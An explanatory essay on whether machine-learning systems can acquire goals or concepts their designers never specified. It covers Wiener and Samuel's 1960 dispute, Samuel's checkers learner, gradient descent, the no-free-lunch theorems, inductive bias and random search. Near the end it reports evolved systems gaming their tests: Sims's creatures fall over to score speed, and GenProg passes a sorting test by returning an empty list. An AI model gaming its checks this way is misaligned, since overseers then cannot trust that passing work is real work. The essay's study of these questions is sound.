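# Whether machine-learning systems can acquire goals or concepts that their designers never specified

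## What designers specify and what they leave to training

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs without writing out every rule. Designers supply a structure with adjustable numbers, examples or experience to learn from, and a measure of success. An automatic procedure then changes the numbers to improve the measure. Most current artificial intelligence is built this way, including the language models behind chatbots. Because designers leave so much of the result to the procedure, the question arises whether a system can acquire ideas or aims that none of them gave it.

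Two computing experts disagreed about this in *Science* in 1960. In May, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, argued against the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Machines, he wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was an IBM checkers program which, after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, could beat the man who had programmed it. He granted that the program weighed only a rigid list of factors, but he found originality in its tactics and in the weights it gave those factors. He also worried that, as such methods spread, designers would lose an effective understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions and might find out too late that it was heading toward a result they did not want.

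Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had programmed Wiener's best example, disagreed with him in September. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also laid down. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

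### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Samuel was defending an old position. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, and she added long notes. In one of them, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She thought the engine could not originate anything, and wrote that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

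A century later, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, named this objection and gave two answers to it. He also pointed out that Lovelace's sentence lacks the word "only", which later writers tended to supply. His first answer was that machines often surprised him, and that people who think this impossible wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. This is a weak reply to Lovelace, because surprise depends on how much the onlooker has already worked out. Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021), objects that Turing replaced Lovelace's question about originating with an easier one. Her example is move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it. She argues that the move, one of many the rules allowed, upset the experts' assumptions but was not original in Lovelace's sense, which would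 require an ability to reinterpret what is expected of a player.

Turing's second answer has lasted better. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He defined these without reference to feelings, as signals that make the events just before them more likely to recur (reward) or less likely (punishment). He expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Given this, he found it strange to claim that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

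Turing then raised a difficulty that bears directly on the later dispute. If a machine's rules of operation describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that learning leaves those rules alone and changes only lesser rules, which are valid temporarily. He drew a parallel with the United States Constitution, presumably because ordinary laws change while it stays in place.

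Given that distinction, Samuel and Wiener disagree less than they thought. Samuel was right that everything a learning program does follows from instructions that somebody wrote and whatever the program encountered as it ran. But this is true of any program, including one that trains a network with billions of weights, so it doesn't help predict what a particular system will contain. Wiener was talking about the lower-level rules that nobody wrote. Going further requires examining each part of a system separately.

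### Samuel's checkers program

The program that the two men argued over is a good place to begin, because Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described nearly every part of it. It chose its moves by looking ahead. From the current board it generated the legal moves, the replies to them, and so on, at least three moves deep in the opening and as many as twenty when captures were in prospect. It scored the boards at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

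score = piece advantage + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the board, a number comparing the two sides in some respect, and each c is that feature's weight.

Samuel specified much of his checkers program himself, including the rules of the game, the look-ahead procedure and a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time and held 22 in reserve. The features included the number of squares to which a side could move, its control of the centre, the guard on its back row and the threat of a fork. He also gave the program what he called a sense of direction, by making a position's score shrink slightly with each move that separated it from the current board. This led the program to choose the quickest win when it was ahead and to prolong the game when it was behind. Without this, a program with two kings against one might find a win at the end of every path and keep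 moving without ever completing one.

Finally, Samuel fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good, no matter how much the program played. He noted that if the sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at that. He described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

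Arthur Samuel let his checkers program learn which 16 of the 38 features to use, and the sign and size of each weight. Two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Beta kept its weights for a whole game while Alpha revised its own after each move, and when Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. To revise them, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier board with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, and Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the earlier board's favour. Features that tracked these errors poorly moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and others replaced them.

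Alpha adjusted its scoring to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones. Samuel saw that it could do this perfectly by relying on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed piece-advantage term prevented this.

Samuel arbitrarily picked 16 features for the first series of 28 games and gave them equal weights. The program learned quickly but erratically. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. By the end, people were describing the program as a better-than-average player, though it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel then made the procedure more stable and ran a second series. After 13 or 14 games, the program reversed the signs of many features that had started with the wrong one. After 42 games, the term with the largest weight combined mobility with control of the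 centre. In all, 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for the program to play better than Samuel.

Wiener had a point about the weights. Samuel could not have ordered the program to use weights he did not know, and for many features he did not even know whether more was better or worse. Samuel's argument holds up for the features themselves. He considered whether the program ought to generate its own, but said nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do it. The closest he came was a recipe he devised for combining features in pairs, which gave 1,404 possible combinations of the 27 simple ones.

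Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported that the program's learning had soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on the inadequacy of the man-made list of features. He had consulted some of the best players in the world to improve the list, but they could not put what they knew into words, or at least not into words he could program. He got better results from the same 27 features by replacing the weighted sum with tables that recorded how groups of features behaved together. On a scale where 1 means that the program ranked the experts' recommended move above every alternative, the weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 and the tables reached 0.48. But he wrote that the goal of having the program generate its own features remained as far in the future as it had seemed in 1959.

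### How training sets a network's weights

In the 1959 paper, Samuel had mentioned and put aside a different approach, which was to start from a randomly connected network and shape its behaviour by reward and punishment. He expected this "neural-net approach", from which current AI systems descend, to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines. But the networks people could build then were so much smaller than animal nervous systems that practical devices looked a long way off.

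An artificial neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the answer. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

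Training needs a number that says how bad the answers are. This is the training objective, and in the simplest case it is an error that training pushes down. The usual method is gradient descent: work out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error and how steeply, and then move each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

new weight = old weight − η × slope

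where the slope is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A network with a single weight, w, illustrates this. It multiplies its input by w, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. The error is the squared difference between the network's answer and the correct one. If w starts at 1, the network answers 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w as close to 3 as one likes. Nobody entered the value 3; it follows from the example and the error together, much as the weights in checkers followed from the games. A modern network does the same with billions of weights and a vast number of examples.

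Such a network differs from Samuel's program in its middle layers. Samuel's features were fixed, and training could change only their weights. In a network, each layer computes features for the next one to use, and since training sets the weights in every layer, it shapes the features too. In principle, this removes the man-made list on which Samuel got stuck. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for instance, started from the rules of chess and other board games and learned by playing itself, with no list of features to choose from.

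The first and longest stage of training a language model is pretraining. The network processes an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the piece that came next, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and zero for 1. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may continue a question with more questions, since one question sometimes follows another in ordinary text.

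Later training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers often begin with example conversations, on which the network again learns to predict the next piece, now in the style of a good answer. They then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the network has no model answer to copy. It produces its own answer, which is then scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This closely fits Turing's definition of reward and punishment. The score may come from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

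Turing also reasoned that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than their number allows. In pretraining, a thousand words of text give a network about a thousand corrections, whereas a pass-or-fail mark on a thousand-word answer gives it one. This is a good reason to do most of the teaching with text.

### Structure, data and objective

Designers therefore influence a trained system by choosing its structure (the formula whose weights training will fill in), its data (which for a game-playing program includes the opponents it meets) and its objective. Structure matters even where it seems neutral, because many settings of the weights will fit the same examples equally well. Whatever leads training to one of these settings rather than another is called inductive bias, and mathematicians have proved that every learner needs it. Samuel's tables beat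 his weighted sum on the same features because they could represent facts that the sum could not, such as that one feature matters only when another is present.

Along each route, a designer may state something outright or let it in without stating it. People arguing about what was "put into" a machine tend to confuse the two. Here, to *specify* something means to state it, in code, in instructions or in labels on the data. Samuel specified that pieces are good. Someone who labels ten thousand photographs "dog" or "cat" specifies that distinction, and a developer who writes a rule of conduct and trains a model on it specifies that rule.

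The objective also implies things that no one states. Training favours them because they lower the error or raise the reward. A language model trained to predict the text of arithmetic books will make fewer errors if it can add. Developers may well have hoped for this, but hoping for a result does not specify it. The objective can just as easily imply something unwelcome. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

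Training data can also contain patterns that designers never meant a system to learn. If every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass, a network can reach a low error by detecting grass. Samuel found an early case of this when bad play by an opponent often distorted his program's learning. When the opponent blundered, the program's score rose, and the learning procedure credited whatever features the program's position had at the time. The blunders were part of the experience Samuel had supplied, but he hadn't meant the program to learn from them. He dealt with the problem by having the program change its weights less when its score rose unexpectedly than when it fell.

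The line between what the objective implies and what the data carry is not sharp, because an objective has no effect until it is applied to data. A rough test is whether the same objective would still reward what the system learned if the data were different but of the same general kind. A grasp of grammar would help with almost any large body of ordinary text, whereas mistaking grass for a cow would help only with a collection in which cows happen to appear on grass. The line around what designers specify is clearer, because one can check the code, instructions and labels for it.

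### What counts as a concept and what counts as a goal

"Concept" and "goal" are terms for describing human minds, so applying them to machines can easily lead to arguments about consciousness. Researchers can give both words narrower meanings that they can check by experiment.

A concept, in this narrower sense, is a variable that a system represents internally and uses to produce its outputs. Researchers test whether a network represents a variable by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read it from the network's internal activity. They test whether the network uses the variable by altering that activity and checking whether the output changes as expected. A feature in Samuel's program with a weight of zero would pass only the first test, since the program would compute it but not use it. People need not have a word for the variable. One of Samuel's features measured how the pieces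 were spread about a diagonal of the board. It had nothing to do with usual checkers lore, and he had found it more or less by accident, but while it had a nonzero weight it was as much a concept of the program's as mobility was.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good responded to the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. When the target turns, the missile turns after it. The computer scientist John McCarthy later argued, in his draft *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), that it is legitimate to ascribe wants or intentions to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about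 a person. Saying that a missile wants to reach its target conveys the prediction that it will take another route if one is blocked.

A training objective is a number that the training procedure optimizes, whereas a goal in this sense is a fact about how the finished system behaves. The two were close in Samuel's program, because the program itself computed the term that defined the task every time it evaluated a board. A trained network usually contains no such term. Training uses the objective to adjust the network's weights, and when training ends, the developers can switch off the code that computed the objective without changing what the network does. Networks with different goals can also earn the same score in training. For example, a checkers network whose goal is to win and one whose goal is to capture pieces will choose the same move on most boards. To tell them apart, one has to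 find a position where the winning move gives a piece away.

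## Why every learner needs built-in assumptions

People who share Samuel's view can argue that a learner needs suitable assumptions, or inductive bias, to find a solution, and that because its designers supply those assumptions, they have in effect already put in whatever it finds. Mathematical proofs support the claim that learners need such assumptions, but whether the conclusion follows depends on exactly what those proofs establish.

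### A learner with nothing but data

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in his 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a completely unbiased learner cannot generalize beyond its training data. Such a learner favours no rule that fits its examples over any other, and for every such rule that puts a new case in one class, another puts it in the other class. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) describes Mitchell's biases as assumptions that go beyond agreement with the training data, such as knowledge of the subject or a preference for simple rules.

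Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a small case. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature (hot or cold), its colour (bright or dull) and its smell (bad or not). That makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible ways for tastiness to depend on the three features. The person has tried six of the eight kinds, and all six were bad. Of the 256 possibilities, four agree with this experience, and they differ only about the two untried kinds:

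| Truth about the two untried kinds | Errors if the guess is "bad, bad" | Errors if the guess is "bad, tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 1 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If the four possibilities are equally likely, any guess will be right about one of the two kinds on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. Even six bad bowls in a row would then give no reason to expect the seventh to be bad.

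More experience doesn't help a learner without built-in assumptions predict cases it hasn't seen. If there are a thousand kinds of bowl and the learner has tried 999, two possibilities remain for the last one, one for each answer. In general, if there are *n* inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* labelled examples, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the examples, and equal numbers of them assign each of the *k* labels to any unseen input.

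### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1996 David Wolpert published a general version of this result, the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Under the theorem, any two learners have the same average score on inputs missing from their training data, when the average gives every possible problem equal weight. If the labels are yes or no, every learner gets half of those inputs wrong on average. The theorem covers every procedure that turns data into predictions, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the examples suggest.

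Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite learning methods. Both hold back part of the data and train each method on the rest. The first scientist keeps the method that predicts the held-back data best, a procedure called cross-validation. The second keeps the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all problems, the two scientists do equally well. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct a problem on which the second scientist wins, and that he cannot imagine a scientist who would prefer the second procedure. But he argues that nobody has managed to state the assumption about the world that justifies preferring the first.

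Wolpert and William Macready published a corresponding theorem for search in 1997. A search algorithm tries candidates one at a time, using the scores so far to pick the next. With three candidates, each either good or bad, there are eight possible ways to assign the scores. If the first candidate is bad, four assignments remain. The second candidate is good in two of them, and so is the third, so no rule for choosing between them can help. Wolpert and Macready proved that, for any number of candidates and scores, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores. For example, averaged over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that moves downhill is no better at finding low ground than one that moves uphill.

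Behind the search theorem is a formula that is more useful than the theorem itself. In simplified form:

expected success = sum over all problems *f* of P(*f*) × s(*f*)

Here P(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, and s(*f*) is the algorithm's success on it. P depends only on the world and s only on the algorithm. An algorithm does well when it succeeds on the problems that come up, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with them. If every problem is equally likely, alignment is impossible because the sum is the same for every algorithm.

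### Bias as an advantage over chance

Montañez and colleagues put learning and search into one framework, in which a search problem has three parts: a space of candidates, a target (the candidates that count as success) and an information resource that guides the search. When the task is to learn a classifier, the candidates are all possible ways of labelling the inputs. The target might be the labellings with an error below 10%, and the resource is the training data.

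Let *p* be the share of the space that the target takes up, which is also the chance that a single random draw will hit it. Let *q* be the algorithm's average chance of hitting the target on each try, given a particular resource. Montañez and colleagues define bias as

bias = (average of *q* over the resources) − *p*

and prove that an algorithm with zero bias has exactly the success rate of random sampling. They call this the futility of bias-free search. The core of the proof takes one line, since average success equals bias plus *p*, by definition.

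They also limit how many resources can be helpful. The share of resources that give a success rate of at least *q*ₘᵢₙ is no greater than

(*p* + bias) / *q*ₘᵢₙ

Suppose that 10 of a million candidates are targets, so *p* is 0.00001, and that a useful search needs a success rate of 1% per try. With zero bias, the average success rate across resources equals *p*, so at most 0.00001 / 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, of the resources can reach 1%. If 1 resource in 1,000 gives a 1% success rate and the others give none, the average already equals *p*, and any more good resources would push it higher. In the paper's example, the space contains 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, 2¹⁰ of them acceptable, and the required success rate is one half. The chance of drawing a good enough dataset is then at most 2⁻⁸⁹.

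They also prove that bias is conserved. For a given algorithm and distribution of resources, the biases toward all possible targets of the same size add up to zero, so any advantage on some targets comes with a disadvantage on others.

These results are correct, but they support the popular argument less than their names suggest. "Bias" here means the size of an advantage over chance, which need not come from anything built into the algorithm. For example, an algorithm might look for a prize hidden in one of a hundred boxes by opening the box whose number is written on a note. If the notes are random, it finds the prize one time in a hundred and its bias is zero. If the notes are always right, it finds the prize every time and its bias is 0.99. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and the prize's location isn't built into it. The information comes from the notes, just as a learner's information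 about its task can come from training data.

The box example also shows a limit to the conservation result, which keeps the distribution of notes fixed as the prize moves. If the notes are truthful, they change whenever the prize moves, and the algorithm finds it in any box. The algorithm still needs an assumption about how the notes relate to the prize, though the same assumption can work for all hundred boxes. If the notes always gave the number before the right one, for example, an algorithm that took them literally would never find the prize.

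The bound also loosens quickly. In the million-candidate example, a bias of only 0.02 gives a limit of about 2, which rules nothing out because no share can exceed 1.

### Whether the average problem resembles real ones

Wolpert's theorem for learning gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the inputs, and almost all of these labellings have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of predicting the next digit after a million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, 0 and 1 are still equally good guesses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier critique by Rao, Gordon and Spears, who described this assumption as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is hardly surprising that all learners are equally good in such a universe.

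Real data can be compressed much further than typical random data. Goldblum and colleagues measure this difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and fewer than two in a million strings of a given length have one that is even 20 bits shorter. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets, including collections of small photographs, they saved far more bits than would be likely by chance.

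Researchers also found that one kind of bias could serve for very different subjects. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into an image by making every column a pixel. Then they trained a convolutional network on the images. Such a network looks for the same local patterns all over an image, which makes sense for photographs but not for a table whose columns could be in any order. The network still predicted well, and the researchers could explain most of its performance by a preference for labellings with short descriptions.

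Language models also seem to be biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic expressions of different lengths; for example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer expressions, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained language models, whose weights are random, showed some bias towards simple sequences.

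Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct relevance to building real models. Wolpert had already replied to this sort of objection. He uses the uniform average over problems as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not claim that all problems are equally likely. Real problems are unevenly distributed, but that alone does not justify choosing a particular algorithm, because the unevenness might suit a different one. Assuming that short programs are more likely means choosing a particular distribution over problems, P(*f*), which the theorems permit.

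The no-free-lunch theorems allow an algorithm to do well on nearly every problem people care about, and Goldblum and colleagues give good evidence that the assumptions built into neural networks come close to fitting those problems. But this evidence is empirical, so it cannot prove that the next problem will resemble earlier ones. It also comes from datasets that people thought worth collecting, and these are presumably more likely than others to contain a pattern.

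### What "simple" means

One weakness of the simplicity reply is that a rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. A rule that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and for any rule, someone could invent a language that gives it a one-letter name. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that many explanations of deep learning go wrong on this point. Classical theory shows that a learner generalizes reliably if it chooses from a sufficiently limited class of rules, whether or not the individual rules are simple. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which they can fit every yes-or-no labelling.

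The classical explanation does not fit modern networks, because their structure does not confine them to a small class of rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image collection with random ones. Networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained with the true labels. Something must lead training to a good rule among the many that fit the data, and researchers commonly call this a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule to its success on new data, so this explanation relies on an unstated, substantive assumption.

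Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that limits how much a rule's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data, based on the length of the rule's shortest description. With 50,000 examples and a description of 1,000 bits, the excess is at most about 8 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The bound holds for any description language chosen before seeing the data, because every language has only a limited number of short descriptions. It guarantees that a short rule that fits the examples will keep working. But whether such a rule exists depends on how well the language suits the problem, so the learner still needs an assumption about which language to use.

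### Where the first assumption could come from

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that past experience and evolution cannot fully explain where learners get their assumptions. Learning which assumptions work is itself a learning problem, with past problems as the examples and the next problem as the unseen case. The same counting argument applies, so if every possible next problem is equally likely, past problems provide no information about it.

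One thought experiment involves a population of creatures, each wired to compute some function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Each day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors answer these three correctly, but if the original population contained every possible function in equal measure, only 1 in 19 will survive a new number on the fourth day, because selection on the first three numbers doesn't make correct answers to other numbers more likely.

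Real evolution did not start from such a population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules in the conditions where life began could form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones. Functions like "return the same number" would then have been common from the start. If so, the first inductive bias came from chemistry, which counts against the claim that assumptions must come from a designer.

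A learner can have a general bias toward rules that are easy to reach from the information already available. The ideal form of this bias is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every possible program and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It predicts by a weighted vote, and the weights of programs that predict badly shrink. No computer can carry it out in full, but it shows how little a learner needs in advance, since it starts without any information about which program will turn out best. A program 100 bits long starts with a weight of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the method's total loss, measured in bits like the error in pretraining, can never exceed that program's by more than about 100 bits. Over a million predictions, that is at most about a ten-thousandth of a bit each on average.

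Ebtekar and colleagues answer the objection about languages by letting programs use everything available to the learner, including existing software and stored data. They accept that what counts as a "short" program then depends on the learner's situation. They call their approach the only known answer to the problem of the first assumption, and cite early evidence that modern networks roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg and colleagues would presumably still ask for a proof that the world favours what is easy for a learner to reach. No such proof exists, and the no-free-lunch theorems give a good reason not to expect one from mathematics alone.

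### Assumptions as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer Wolpert without claiming anything about the world in general. They accept a weaker theorem, which doesn't need the uniform average: every learner that takes only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. But they point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. The set contains the bias, and the user can supply a different set for each task.

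One learning method picks, from a given list of *N* candidates, the one that made the fewest errors on *n* examples. Its expected error on new cases exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *N* / (2*n*)), which is about 2.6 percentage points for a million candidates and 10,000 examples. This guarantee holds for any source of examples, provided that each example is drawn independently from that source and the new cases come from it too. A method that picks the candidate with the most errors ends up close to the worst one on the list. Given the list, there is a provable reason to prefer the first method.

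This justifies the method but not the choice of candidates. If all million candidates are bad, the method will find the least bad one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that defending the choice requires further assumptions, which also need defending, and that this leads back to the general problem of justifying any inference from past to future. They also note that the method and the candidates are hard to separate in deep learning.

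In the dispute about what designers put in, how the work is divided between designer and program matters more than why built-in assumptions are justified. Samuel's list of features and his weighted sum together defined a set of candidate rules. The set excluded many rules, which became a problem when the program stopped improving. But it included every setting of the weights, good and bad, and did not indicate which would win.

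### A preference is not a description

A learner needs a preference among solutions, but it doesn't follow, as the popular argument claims, that its designers must have supplied the solution. An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows the difference. It uses functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. There are 19¹⁹ such functions, about 2 × 10²⁴. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what 0 maps to. Without a bias, all 19 possible answers are equally good.

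Suppose the learner's designers build in a preference for straight lines, functions of the form *ax* + *b*. Only 361 functions have this form. The one that fits the examples is "return the same number", so the learner answers 0. The preference ruled out most of the possible functions, so the defenders of built-in assumptions are right that it was indispensable. But it didn't favor any of the 361 lines over the others, and the data determined the slope and the starting value. Given different examples, the same learner would have found a different line, perhaps one its designers had never thought of.

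In other cases the argument would succeed, because the designers would have had to supply a large part of the answer. The function *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits the same three examples and turns 0 into −352. A learner could prefer it after seeing only those examples if its designers had restricted the candidates to functions that begin *x*³ − 23*x*². For a real system, then, it matters how specific the bias had to be. A neural network's bias can be very general. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image-recognition network, close to the best of its time, whose code fits into 280 characters. The code relies on a large programming library, but neither contains a description of a frog or a ship.

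Designers may not have stated a learner's preference for some solutions over others, because this inductive bias can come from the training method without anyone writing it into the program. Suppose a network has two inputs and two weights, and its answer is the first input times *w*₁ plus the second times *w*₂. Its one training example pairs the inputs 1 and 2 with the correct answer 5. Many weights fit this perfectly, including 5 and 0, 3 and 1, or 1 and 2. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes *w*₂ twice as fast as *w*₁, because the second input is twice as large, and it arrives at 1 and 2. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that this is true in general of linear models with more weights than examples.

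A bias of this kind matters most when new cases differ from the training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate? (2026)* separates two tasks that the simplicity reply tends to treat as one. Regularities such as smoothness can let a learner fill in the gaps between its examples, but they are local and do not determine what happens far from those examples. In the two-weight network, suppose the second input is twice the first in every training example, and the correct answer is always five times the first. All three pairs of weights then give the right answers, and more examples of the same kind cannot distinguish them. But if the inputs are 1 and 0, the three pairs give 5, 3 and 1. The network that gradient descent produced will output 1, though its designers may never have considered the case.

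## What random search can and cannot find

One way to measure how much guidance a learning method provides is to compare it with random search, which draws candidates by chance and keeps those that pass a test. Random search cannot choose a promising candidate to try next, so if it does well, its success must come from something else, such as the pool of candidates or the test.

### The arithmetic of blind search

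Suppose a share *p* of all candidates would pass the test, and each try is an independent draw. The search always makes a first try. With probability 1 − *p* that try fails, and the search is back where it began. The expected number of tries, *E*, therefore satisfies

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*

which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If one candidate in a thousand is good, the search takes a thousand tries on average, though the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries is only about 63%. A search with zero bias, as Montañez and colleagues define it, succeeds at the same rate.

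The share of good candidates shrinks quickly as the test gets harder. A function that answers yes or no at random matches any one label half the time, so it matches *n* labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. Matching 16 labels takes 65,536 tries on average, and matching 32 takes about 4.3 billion. Matching 300 takes more tries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A function found this way would still be right only half the time on new inputs.

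Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, made a similar estimate for Pythia 31M, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They calculated that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to set a network's weights before training would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of matching the trained weights, or nearby weights that behave almost identically. The method tends to underestimate such probabilities, and very different weights might work just as well, so the chance of drawing an equally good model is presumably higher, but it would have to be hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude higher for blind search to be practical.

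Picking out candidates that make up a share *p* of the whole takes log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The 16 labels take 16 bits, and Pythia takes about 1.2 billion. Any method that finds such a network in a reasonable time must get most of that information from a source other than chance.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search makes random changes to candidates that have already scored well. It begins with a population of candidates, scores each one with a test called a fitness function, discards the low scorers and makes randomly altered copies of the rest. Then it scores the copies and repeats.

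A puzzle with a secret string of 100 bits shows how much partial credit can help a random search. Blind guessing takes about 10³⁰ tries. Now suppose the test reports how many bits are correct, and a program flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, undoing the flip if the score falls. If it starts with 50 wrong bits, it needs 100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1 tries on average, or about 450. If the test reports only whether the whole string is right, all wrong strings score the same, so the score can't guide the search. The flips are equally random in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from the partial credit.

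Researchers often fail to foresee what will pass the tests they write. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this. In the 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on how fast they moved. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but some of the creatures became tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over. In another case, a system called GenProg was evolving a repair for a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the test because it contains nothing out of order.

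Sims specified the physics and the score, but he did not specify that his creatures should fall over. They did what the score rewarded, and the result was surprising because the score differed from what he wanted.

### Guess and Check

Neural networks allow a purer comparison between guidance and chance, because researchers can remove gradient descent and keep everything else the same. The simplest way to do this is a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws every weight in the network at random and runs the network on the training examples. If the network gets any of them wrong, the procedure throws away all the weights and draws again. Once a network gets every example right, researchers test it on new examples.

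Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried this with a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, that had more than 10,000 weights. The task was to tell apart two classes of image, such as two handwritten digits, after training on 2 to 32 examples. A network this large can fit all the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Guess and Check accepts any network that fits the training images, including one that fails this badly. Yet the networks it found did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent.

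To explain this, the researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up much more space than those that don't. Gradient descent might then succeed simply because it is likely to end up in the larger space.

The result comes from comparing only networks with similar training errors, measured after Chiang and colleagues put the networks' weights on a common scale. They rescaled the weights because, once a network's answers are right, multiplying all its weights by a large number lowers its training error without changing those answers. In slides about the work, they acknowledged that gradient descent would do far better without this grouping by error, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have higher errors.

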